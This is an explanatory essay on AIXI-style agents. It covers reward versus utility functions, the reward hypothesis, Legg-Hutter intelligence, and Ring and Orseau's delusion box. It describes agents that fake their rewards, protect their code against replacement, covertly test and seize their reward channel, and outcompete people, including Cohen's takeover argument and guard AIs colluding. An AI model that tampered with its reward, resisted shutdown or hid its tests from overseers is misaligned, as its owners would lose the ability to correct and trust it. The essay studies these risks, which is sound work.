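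The argument requires the two programs to produce the same percepts after every sequence of actions, which is a demanding condition. If the owner comes home next week, feels grit under her feet and stops pressing the button, the programs' percepts differ, and AIXI has a reason to remove the dust. Most things people care about in a flat probably affect somebody's behaviour eventually, and so affect the reward.

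Some harms never affect the reward. Dust might damage a child's lungs years after the robot's last cycle, or cause harm that nobody who influences the reward ever notices. The agent might also be able to keep bad news out of its own percepts. Later authors studied this possibility with an imagined device called the delusion box.

### Evidence and value

Defenders of reward can point out that no agent has direct access to the world. In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Anja Heinisch proposed replacing AIXI's reward with a utility function over histories. A commenter objected that a machine told to care about the world would still have to distinguish real utility from apparent utility using only sensory data.

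The commenter is right that an agent, whether a person or AIXI, learns about the outside world only through its percepts. But that doesn't mean everything the agent values must lie in its percepts. The owner knows about her floor only through her eyes and feet, but she would not accept glasses that made every floor look clean as a substitute for cleaning. Hutter chose to make AIXI value only part of its percept, and a designer could accept the same limits on evidence and choose differently.

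The two bedrooms give a numerical example of the difference. If the robot has one cycle left, it can either mop the bedroom, which removes any dust, earns 0 and leaves the picture unchanged, or brush the hallway, which earns 0.05. We can compare AIXI with an agent that has the same history, programs and weights but adds 1 to its score if the bedroom is actually free of dust at the end.

| Last action | Value for AIXI | Value for the agent that also values the floor |
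|---|---|---|
| Mop the bedroom | 0 | 1 |
| Brush the hallway | 0.05 | 8/9 + 0.05 ≈ 0.94 |

AIXI brushes the hallway, while the other agent mops it. Both assign the same probability to there being dust, and neither will ever receive a percept that shows whether there is any.

The same example gives some support to Hutter's choice. The probability of 1/9 comes entirely from the program lengths, and no observation can correct it. If the longer program had 26 bits instead of 23, the probability of dust would be 1/65, and the agent that values the floor would brush the hallway too. Since the lengths depend on the universal machine, this agent acts on a partly arbitrary belief. AIXI's choice of machine matters as well, as the dogmatic prior showed, but AIXI is at least unaffected by arbitrary weights between worlds that no experience could tell apart. Whether this is a virtue depends on whether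 one thinks the dust matters when nobody can detect it, and the child with damaged lungs suggests that it can.

Heinisch's case against the reward starts with a man called Bob, who rewards AIXI by pressing a button. A sufficiently clever AIXI would find that it could threaten or deceive Bob, or get someone else to press the button. Heinisch pictures the rewards as bars on a screen, which the agent wants to be as high as possible and cannot connect to any pattern in the environment. The picture of the screen is helpful, but the claim about patterns overstates the problem. AIXI's programs must connect the bars to patterns in the environment to predict them. AIXI may know that the bars rise when Bob is satisfied, but it has no reason to want him satisfied if they will rise anyway.

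Heinisch concedes that a utility function is strictly harder to supply than a reward. One can always turn a reward into a utility function by adding up the rewards in a history, whereas a utility function has to be known ahead of time. She considers a utility function strictly safer for the same reasons. That seems too quick, because an owner who finds that she has been rewarding the wrong thing can start rewarding something else, but a mistake in a utility function that nobody can change is permanent.

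### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is reinforcement learning's version of Hutter's claim that every problem fits. It states that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts it among the field's dogmas. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without accepting or rejecting it outright.

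They define a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The ranking must cover every pair of lotteries, although it may rank two as equal. If lottery A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must rank at least as high as C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change their order. If A ranks above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must rank equal to B.

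If a ranking meets these conditions, we can assign every history a utility so that better lotteries have higher expected utility. The reward for each step can then be the change in utility it causes. If the utility of the robot's history goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, then down to 4, the rewards are 2, 3 and −1, which add up to the final utility of 4.

These rewards may depend on the whole history. Much of reinforcement learning uses the simpler Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Suppose a robot has two cycles to clean the kitchen and the bathroom, one per cycle, and its observations are the same throughout. Its owner wants both rooms cleaned, in either order. If each room has a fixed reward, cleaning the kitchen and then the bathroom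 scores higher than cleaning the kitchen twice only if the bathroom has the higher reward, but for the reverse order to score higher than cleaning the bathroom twice, the kitchen must have the higher reward, and both can't be true. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition that excludes such goals. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in their utilities by a discount factor, but it must not reverse their order.

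AIXI does not need the fifth condition, because its environment can compute the reward from everything that has happened. For example, the owner can remember which room the robot cleaned yesterday and reward it accordingly.

The other four conditions still exclude some goals that people seem to have. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with a constraint, such as cleaning as many rooms as possible while breaking at most half a vase on average. Under this goal, a plan that cleans one room and breaks nothing beats a plan that cleans three rooms and always breaks a vase, because the second plan violates the constraint. If a coin flip decides between following each plan and doing nothing, the first plan averages half a room, while the second averages one and a half rooms and half a vase. The constraint allows this, so the second plan now ranks higher. Because mixing reverses the order, no reward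 whose expected sum the agent maximises can reproduce this ranking. One could reply that a sensible owner would instead subtract a fixed amount of reward for each broken vase, which would combine both concerns into a single number.

A more important limitation for AIXI is that the histories in this theory consist only of observations and actions. Bowling and colleagues state that their notion of a goal makes no reference to the environment, so wanting a bedroom to be clean, rather than just to look clean every time, is not a goal in their sense. They also assume that two policies rank equally if they lead to the same histories with the same probabilities, which amounts to assuming AIXI's indifference between the two bedrooms. Their theorem cannot show that people's goals concern only experience, although it makes precise what a reward can express about experience.

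They also consider a designer who has observations of her own and sends the agent rewards based on them. This fits the owner better, since she may walk across the bedroom barefoot and notice dust that the camera misses. But the rewards are then limited by her senses instead of the robot's, and if the dust is too fine for her feet as well, no reward she sends can distinguish the two bedrooms. The result also assumes that the agent receives the number her observations call for. If the robot can get that number in some other way, maximising it may no longer satisfy her.

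### Measuring intelligence by reward

The Legg–Hutter score, which AIXI maximises, has the reward in the same place. Legg and Hutter looked at ten definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for the score of a policy π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V is the expected total reward that the policy earns in μ. The limit on total reward removes the need for a discount.

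The formula has no symbol for the goal because, as Legg and Hutter explain, the goal is implicit in the environment, which determines when rewards occur. The same flat is therefore two different environments if one owner rewards clean floors and another rewards dirty ones. Suppose each environment has a complexity of 10 bits. A robot that finds out what its owner rewards might earn 0.9 in each, which adds 1.8 × 2<sup>−10</sup> to its score. A robot that always cleans earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, which adds only 1.0 × 2<sup>−10</sup>.

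Legg and Hutter intend this result. Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores very low because it can do nothing else. The definition is suited to measuring how well a machine can take on new tasks. But it also counts a robot's lasting commitment to clean floors as a lack of ability, even if the robot understands exactly what the other owner would reward and declines to do it.

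Within a single environment, too, the score depends only on reward. A robot that earns its reward by grinding dust scores as well as one that earns the same reward by removing it. Legg and Hutter themselves describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The structure of that environment has no effect on the reward, so even an agent that does nothing gets the maximum score. AIXI's top score is therefore not an independent argument for placing the goal in the percept.

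Other objections to the measure concern its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor to favour simple ones. The weights also make the measure hard to use. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that one can compute it only in the limit, so building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

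Legg and Hutter discuss where to place the reward in answering a critic who doubts that total rewards in a real universe would stay below a fixed limit. They grant that the universe contains no rewards for particular agents. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and in humans this interpretation happens inside, as when a hot object causes pain. Even so, they argue against placing the reward in the agent. If the agent had complete control over its reward, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs, and the framework would become meaningless.

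They think a more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. They make the goal system part of the environment because this is simpler and sufficient for their purposes.

A separate goal system would, in theory, be an improvement. It could read the dirt directly from the environment's work tape, so a weak camera or an absent owner could not distort the reward, and the two bedrooms would bring different rewards. But the system would still send AIXI a number, and AIXI would maximise that number rather than the cleanliness used to compute it. This difference does not affect AIXI's behaviour as long as its actions cannot influence the goal system or the channel that carries the number.

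## What would the agent do if it could alter its own percepts?

A reward-maximising agent that could alter its own percepts would set its reward to the maximum if it thought it likely enough that it had this power. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues this for agents built like AIXI, and compares the reward agent with three others with different goals. According to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier on a mailing list that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and would then not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

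Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", which they describe as less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Some of the arguments are short calculations that readers can check, while others depend on what Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to do.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, which for the cleaning robot means the flat, the owner and her cat. The delusion box lies between the inner environment and the agent's input, and the agent programs it. Each action therefore has two parts, a program d for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. If the inner environment produces the percept ê in cycle t, the agent receives

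$$e_t = d_t(\hat{e}_t)$$

At first d is the identity function, so every percept passes through unchanged.

For the robot, the box could be a small computer on the cable between its sensors and its main processor. The robot might send this computer the program "keep the picture and replace the number with 1". The robot would then receive a reward of 1 in every cycle, wherever the owner set her dial. Another program could replace both the picture and the number.

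The box stands for any means of altering one's own input. Ring and Orseau think an intelligent agent in the real world will probably have considerable control over its immediate surroundings, including the hardware that delivers its reward. They also assume that the inner environment has no access to the program in the box. The robot's owner, for example, may notice that her floors are dirty but cannot see why the robot has stopped cleaning them.

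The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts. Some programs in its mixture describe worlds with a box and others describe worlds without one, so the probability that a box exists is the combined posterior weight of the programs that include one. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for this probability to be as high as their arguments need, and leave open how an agent would come to believe that tampering is worthwhile.

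### Four agents with different goals

All four agents choose their actions with the same tree of maxima and averages as AIXI, using some prior ρ over environments. They differ in the utility function that scores each cycle and in how much each future cycle counts.

| Agent | Utility in a cycle | Cycles that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in the percept | The next m, all equally |
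| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts so far first satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the percept correctly, otherwise 0 | The next m, all equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which is higher the less probable the history was | Only the one m steps ahead |

If ρ is the universal mixture ξ, the reward-maximising agent is AIXI.

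### When the reward agent uses the box

Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects to earn without the box. If we state values as averages per cycle, the highest possible value is 1.

An agent that tells the box to output 1 receives 1 in every world that has a box. In the other worlds it receives at least 0. The value of using the box is therefore at least P. An agent that works honestly receives r̄ in the worlds with a box and at most 1 in the worlds without one, so the value of honest work is at most

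$$P\,\bar{r} + (1-P) = 1 - P\,(1-\bar{r})$$

Using the box is certain to be better once P exceeds this amount, which happens when

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

| Average honest reward r̄ | The agent uses the box at the latest when P exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An owner can thus raise the bound by giving higher rewards. If she always gives the full reward, the bound is 1. No probability can exceed 1, so the robot has nothing to gain from tampering. But the robot then can't learn what she wants from the reward, because it never varies.

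The true threshold can be far lower than this upper bound. Ring and Orseau assume the worst case for trying the box in worlds that don't have one: honest work always earns 1, and an attempt to use the missing box earns 0 for as long as the agent plans ahead. A real robot could try the box once and go back to cleaning if nothing happened. Suppose it earns 0.9 per cycle from honest work and has n cycles left. It loses 0.9 once if the attempt fails and gains 0.1 in every cycle if it succeeds. The attempt is worthwhile if P exceeds 9/(n + 9), which is about 8 per cent for 100 cycles and less than 1 per cent for 1,000.

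However, the calculation favours the box by assuming that the agent receives 1 in every cycle after it starts tampering, as though nobody would ever stop it. If the owner scraps a robot that no longer cleans, the box is worth less than P and the bound no longer holds.

The reward agent needs to change only the number, so it can still see the flat and reason about it. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use but point out this difference. They also note that a Gödel machine would not prevent an agent from using the box. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed this program to rewrite itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, and the box is an improvement by the agent's own standard.

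The older term "wireheading" comes from 1950s experiments in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considers the delusion box precisely analogous to those experiments only for the reward agent, since the other three agents have no reward signal.

### A test in a small grid

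In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) tested a computable approximation of AIXI on grids of 7 to 20 tiles a side. The agent normally earned reward by finding a dispenser and lost some whenever it moved or hit a wall. One blue tile worked like a delusion box. Once the agent stepped on it, every later percept contained a reward of about 10<sup>16</sup>, far more than the agent could earn from the dispenser.

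The agents did not always find this opportunity, because they could search only a limited number of possible futures. They consistently went to the blue tile when the researchers let them plan far enough ahead. In another version, the reward depended on what the agent observed, and the tile made it see gold wherever it went. The agent went to that tile too. Majha and colleagues point out that an agent has no reason to alter its observations if its reward does not depend on them.

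These runs are consistent with Ring and Orseau's argument, but they test only its easier part. The agent started with a map of everything except the dispenser, and the false reward was very large. The runs show that a planner takes a tampering option it can foresee, but not how an agent would discover such an option in a world it has to learn from scratch.

### Goals and predictions are easy to fake too

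Replacing the reward with a goal does not help if the goal still concerns percepts. Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal as a condition on its percepts, such as "receive a picture of a clean kitchen", and the box can produce that picture immediately.

The agent prefers the box because it is faster. Each cycle of delay halves the value of reaching the goal. If the shortest sequence of percepts that satisfies the goal has s percepts, faking it is worth at least P × 2<sup>−s</sup>. If honest work takes l cycles, it is worth 2<sup>−l</sup>. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

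$$P > 2^{\,s-l}$$

In the kitchen example, s is 1. The robot fakes the picture once P exceeds 1/4 if cleaning takes three cycles, or 1/512 if it takes ten.

The threshold is so low largely because the discount is steep. If each cycle of delay reduced the value by only 1 per cent, the threshold for the ten-cycle job would be about 0.91 instead of 1/512. The calculation also assumes that honest work is certain to succeed. A goal-seeker that might fail to clean the kitchen would have another reason to fake the picture, even without a discount. A designer might instead define the goal over the world the agent infers from its percepts, but that would be a different kind of agent from the one Ring and Orseau analyse.

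The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its input predictable. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> ρ(q) errors before it has learned the true environment q. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for the flat has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, which means about a thousand errors. The combined weight of all the worlds with a box is greater than the weight of any one of them, say 2<sup>−10</sup>, so the agent needs only about ten errors to become confident that it has a box. It can then program the box to show a blank picture forever and avoid nearly all the errors it would have made while learning about the flat.

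Unlike the reward agent, these two agents have to replace what they see. The predictor stops getting information about the flat, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to what drugs do to people. A predictor could reach the same result without a box by driving into a dark cupboard and staying there.

### Why the knowledge-seeker is different

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Its utility is higher when ρ(h), the total prior weight of the programs that fit the history h, is lower.

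Suppose the robot already knows that it has a delusion box, and three programs, each describing a flat with different furniture, still fit its history. Their weights are 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32, which add up to 1/8. If the robot programs the box to show a blank picture, all three programs predict a blank picture, so it can't rule any of them out and the utility stays at −1/8. If it lets the real pictures through, it can eventually rule out two of them. If the true program is one of the lighter two, the utility rises to −1/32.

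The same argument holds in general. While the box produces the agent's percepts, the agent cannot reduce ρ(h) below the combined weight of all the worlds with a box. The true world is only one of these and weighs less than all of them together, so the agent can reduce ρ(h) further by observing it. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained more simply that an agent cannot give itself new knowledge, because it already knows what it would put into its input. He thought gaining knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal an agent cannot fake, though he said he was not sure.

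Ring and Orseau claim less than this explanation suggests. Their claim applies to an agent that already knows its true environment and uses that knowledge to foresee which actions will rule out the most programs, although its utility still depends on ρ as if it did not know. They expect an agent that has to learn its environment to behave similarly, but they do not prove it. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. It might well use the box once, since seeing it work would rule out every world without one.

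### Knowledge and noise

The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent works only in deterministic environments. Orseau told Muehlhauser that it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television for ever, and he conceded that one could call this a form of self-delusion. Because the agent's programs are all deterministic, it has to treat each random pattern on the screen as a new fact about the world, and new patterns never stop appearing.

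Orseau developed the agent further in a solo conference paper in 2011 and then in a longer version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014). He describes it as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the agent as defined in 2014 maximises the expected value of −log ξ, where ξ is the probability the universal mixture gives to the percepts. With a base-2 logarithm, the agent gains one bit whenever it halves the remaining weight, so reducing the weight from 1/8 to 1/16 is worth as much as reducing it from 1/1,024 to 1/2,048. Under the earlier utility, −ρ(h), the first reduction adds 0.0625 and the second only about 0.0005.

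The expected value of −log ξ is the entropy of the percepts, a measure of how unpredictable they are. In a deterministic world, entropy is a good measure of what the agent can learn, because a percept is unpredictable only if the remaining programs predict different percepts. In a world with chance, a percept can also be unpredictable when all the programs assign it the same probability. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) therefore replaces entropy with information gain, which measures how much a percept is expected to change the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in.

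The difference matters if the robot can either watch a television that randomly shows a black or white screen each cycle or open the door to a spare room. The robot is 90 per cent sure the room is empty.

| Action | Entropy of the percept | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the television for a cycle | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Open the door | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

An agent that seeks entropy watches the television in every cycle and never opens the door, while one that seeks information opens the door because it already knows each screen is equally likely to be black or white. According to Orseau and colleagues, their new agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

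Knowledge-seekers also avoid the conflict between learning about the world and collecting reward, because learning is their only goal. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both kinds are strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, meaning that their value approaches the best possible by their own standard of knowledge.

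The same paper describes a problem with using ξ unchanged. Because ξ is a semimeasure, its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Suppose an action leads to a single known percept with probability 1/2 and otherwise to no percept. The entropy formula gives −½ log<sub>2</sub> ½, or half a bit, even though the agent would learn nothing from the percept. An entropy-seeker may so choose an uninformative action over one that would let it tell two environments apart. Rescaling ξ so that its probabilities add up to 1 removes this half bit.

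Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as designed. That is a reasonable judgment of the design, but the owner wanted a clean flat, and the knowledge-seeker has no reward she could use to make it clean. Orseau considers this an advantage, since an agent that depends on a teacher for its rewards is not fully autonomous. The robot would clean her floor only if it could learn something by doing so, and it might also take her piano apart to learn from it.

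### When the environment can rewrite the agent's code

So far the agent could tamper with its percepts without risk to itself. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and write the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, like a file on the robot's memory card, but it runs on an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the world. Each action has a third part, in which the agent proposes its own code for the next cycle. The environment then returns the code that will actually run, which may be different.

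An agent can now "die", in the sense that other code replaces the code that pursued its goal. Ring and Orseau therefore add a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best possible reward agent behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent under two conditions:

- The only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and programs the box to output a reward of 0.
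- The agent can fake its reward and still receive everything the inner environment produces, including the true reward.

As long as the reward agent's code is intact, the agent can set the box to 1 and receive the full reward. If the simpleton replaces that code, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running, and so is the survival agent's utility. Since both agents give the same weight to future cycles, they rank all plans the same way.

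To see how this changes the robot's behaviour, suppose it has 100 cycles left. It can clean the landing, which earns 0.9 per cycle but carries a 5 per cent risk that the simpleton will replace its code after 50 cycles. It can also hide in a cupboard, where it earns nothing from the owner but is completely safe.

| Plan | Expected reward without the box | Expected reward with the box |
|---|---|---|
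| Clean the landing | 87.75 | 97.5 |
| Hide in the cupboard | 0 | 100 |

Without the box, cleaning the landing is clearly better. With it, both plans give a reward of 1 per cycle for as long as the code survives, so the robot chooses hiding, which puts the code at less risk. If the owner were likely to replace the code of an idle robot, hiding would be riskier than cleaning, and the robot would clean the landing to protect its code.

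The result depends on what the replacement code does. If the simpleton programmed the box to output 1 instead of 0, the reward would continue after the replacement, and the reward agent, which protects its code only to keep the reward high, would have no reason to resist. The survival agent would still resist, because its utility depends on the code itself. Ring and Orseau chose a special case, though a plausible one, since in practice the owner would presumably install a program that removes the faked reward.

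*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Ring and Orseau's agents do both, so self-modification is not the source of the trouble here. The reward agent has no reason to change its goal, but the box lets it satisfy that goal without doing the work.

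Ring and Orseau argue for the equivalence only for agents that already know their environment. They consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent will behave similarly, and identically in the limit, but they don't prove it. A learning agent could fail even at survival. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the survival agent's code for one cycle whenever the agent takes action 0, and then restores it. After enough deletions, the agent never takes action 0 again, so it will not find out if the action later becomes harmless, or even necessary for its survival.

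For the goal-seeker and the predictor, survival conflicts with using the box. Both have to replace their percepts to fake success, which leaves them unable to see threats coming. Ring and Orseau think the goal-seeker will either reach its goal without the box or use the box after making itself safe, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The predictor has a harder choice, because the information it needs to stay alive also causes prediction errors. They suspect it will find the box "quite appealing".

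The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, since a simpleton learns nothing. Ring and Orseau expect the threat to its code to make it more timid, but argue that it does not become a survival agent. They illustrate this with a simpler agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept surprises it. This agent has to survive because it needs its intelligence to be surprised. But survival alone does not bring surprises, so even a robot that was perfectly safe in a dark cupboard would have a reason to come out.

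## Would an agent that has to learn what its reward measures try to seize it?

An agent that has to learn what its reward measures would probably try to seize the reward if it plans far ahead, can test its ideas with little loss and expects to keep what it seizes. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Ring and Orseau had argued that a reward agent uses a delusion box once it is confident enough that it has one, but they left open how it would come to believe this. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's answer is that an agent that has to find out where its reward comes from has a reason to test whether it can produce the reward itself.

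### Two explanations of the same rewards

Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always accurately reflects how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number in the picture and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent learns how its actions change the number and chooses the actions that raise it.

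The magic box removes the usual worry that people might measure the wrong thing. The agent still has to work out what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- The reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model, and it is the task hypothesis in what follows.
- The reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls this the proximal model, and it is the sensor hypothesis in what follows.

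There are others, such as the number that travels down the wire after the program has read the picture. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, all of them predict the same rewards. Since both hypotheses give the past rewards the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights where they were at the start:

$$\frac{w(\text{sensor}\mid h)}{w(\text{task}\mid h)} = \frac{w(\text{sensor})}{w(\text{task})}$$

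Ten more years of honest work would not change this ratio. But the agent can test these hypotheses, unlike the two programs in the bedroom example, which no sequence of actions could distinguish. If the agent holds a paper with a different number in front of the camera, the hypotheses predict different rewards, and the reward matches the number on the paper.

The agent is then right to give up the task hypothesis. As Cohen says, the two hypotheses are equally correct until something interrupts the channel. After that, only the sensor hypothesis is true, because the builders connected the reward to the camera, whatever they intended.

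### What a test is worth

Suppose the cleaning robot earns 0.9 per step from honest work and has 10,000 steps left. It assigns a probability of 0.01 to the sensor hypothesis, that its reward is whatever number the radio receiver reports. AIXI would give roughly this weight to a program six or seven bits longer than its rival.

A spare remote control lies on a low shelf, and the robot can turn its dial with the brush. If the receiver reports 1 while the owner's own dial still stands at 0.9, the sensor hypothesis is true. The robot can then collect 1 instead of 0.9 in every later step, so the expected gain from the test is about

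$$0.01 \times (1 - 0.9) \times 10{,}000 = 10$$

The test takes one step away from cleaning, so it costs at most 0.9. AIXI would accept this exchange for the same reason that it tried the balcony. The result depends on the numbers, though:

| Probability of the sensor hypothesis | Steps left | Expected gain | Largest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
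| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.9 |

The calculation also leaves out the owner's reaction. If she sees the robot fiddling with the remote and scraps it, the robot loses about 9,000 units of future reward. A one-in-900 chance of this cancels the expected gain. The test therefore has to be nearly invisible or look like an accident, as well as sacrifice little reward.

### The six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in the interview:

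1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes paying for information when the information is worth the price.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the task hypothesis.
4. It can test the hypotheses at little cost.
5. Its possible actions are varied enough that some sequence of them would give it lasting control over its reward.
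6. It can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets the assumptions about hypotheses and planning by construction, because its mixture contains every computable explanation of the reward and its formula accounts for the value of information. Whether it meets the other four depends on its universal machine, its horizon and its environment.

For agents in general, Cohen defends the assumption about hypotheses with a series of unfamiliar video games that the agent plays fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the early attempts to work out what earns points and the later ones to earn them. He concedes that a program can succeed on a narrow task without this reasoning. He also concedes that agents need not satisfy the assumption of rational planning, since he has designed one that violates it, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to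 lead to agents that satisfy it.

The assumption about bias seems the most open to dispute. Cohen thinks it fails for a chess program. "Reward follows when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that includes the Earth, a computer on it and software that judges the game. A program that can only move pieces would also struggle to test one hypothesis against the other. He thinks the assumption holds for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras, computers and people, because the sensor hypothesis then adds little to a model the agent needs anyway.

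This intuition is plausible, but it concerns the lengths of programs that nobody has written. For AIXI, whether it holds also depends on the choice of universal machine, and Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows how much a few bits can matter. We could in principle choose a machine that makes the task hypothesis very short, but we would have to write the task as a program, and Hutter used a reward because we usually can't do that.

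One of the interviewers, Luca, suggests that during training the designers could put paper in front of the camera a few times and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some signal for "doesn't count", such as a button. The sensor hypothesis could then become "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". The exception makes the hypothesis longer and so less probable, and Cohen would like to see research on whether designers could make it long enough for the agent to ignore it. One difficulty is that a single clause about the button covers every demonstration that uses it, so a hundred demonstrations would add hardly more length than one.

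The assumption that a test uses up little of the reward an agent cares about fails when the agent has a short horizon. If an agent cares only about its next five rewards, a one-step test uses up a fifth of them.

### From tampering to guarding the reward

A robot that turns a dial has not yet harmed anyone, but Cohen reaches his more alarming conclusion by considering how people would respond. They will soon intervene if a robot stops cleaning, or if a machine rewrites its own memory so that the reward always reads 1. Tampering therefore brings little reward over a long life unless the agent also prevents people from undoing it.

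Cohen thinks an agent with a very long horizon would have no natural point at which to stop securing its reward. If it can raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, it will, even if the remaining danger is something like a comet, and nothing in its goal penalises using energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. Cohen and Hutter went further in an article for general readers, The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, writing that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

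Seizing the reward requires more than the test did, because the agent must expect to succeed. Suppose that honest work earns the robot 0.9 per step, a successful seizure earns 1 per step, and a failed one earns nothing from then on. Seizing the reward is better only if the chance of success exceeds 90 per cent. If honest work earned 0.5, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Cohen similarly concludes that tampering would be a poor plan for agents of moderate ability, because people would shut them down if they did anything that looked bad.

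That is only partly reassuring, because a robot that puts its chance at 80 per cent keeps cleaning, and its owner cannot tell from the clean floors what it would do at 95 per cent.

The step also needs a horizon long enough for distant threats to matter. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, receiving a reward of 1 at every step from step 1,000 onwards is worth less in total than one hundredth of a reward of 1 now. Such an agent would still respond to an owner reaching for the switch, but not to a comet due in a thousand years.

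Fin, the other interviewer, objects that taking over the world is very hard and that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard. He says his argument moves the uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, which people can then disagree about. He thinks it plausible, though not particularly likely, that agents this advanced are eighty years away.

Cohen doubts that other AI systems could keep such an agent in check, because guards that also maximise reward would have the same interest as the agent they guard. The more advanced agent could offer to run a helper program that secures maximal reward for all of them for ever, and he sees no reason for the guards to refuse. He also doubts that rewarding one agent for thwarting another would work, since the arrangement would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage.

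This reply applies only to guards that plan far ahead for reward. A guard with a short horizon has nothing to gain from a promise about the distant future. Even a guard with a long horizon would have to believe the stronger agent will keep its promise once it no longer needs the guard's silence.

If the agent in the magic box example were convinced of the task hypothesis, it would raise the number by improving the world. Cohen grants that even this agent might seek power to make sure that things go well. If a human judge replaced the box, the task hypothesis would give the agent a reason for restraint, since the judge might not be satisfied with a machine that had taken over the world to satisfy her. The conflict with people comes from the sensor hypothesis, under which their satisfaction no longer affects the reward.

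### How Hutter's view changed

Hutter had considered the problem long before 2022. In the closing discussion of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent might increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He argued that any successful AI would bring the same social problem, because anything more intelligent than people can manipulate them. He therefore did not regard it as a fault of AIXI in particular.

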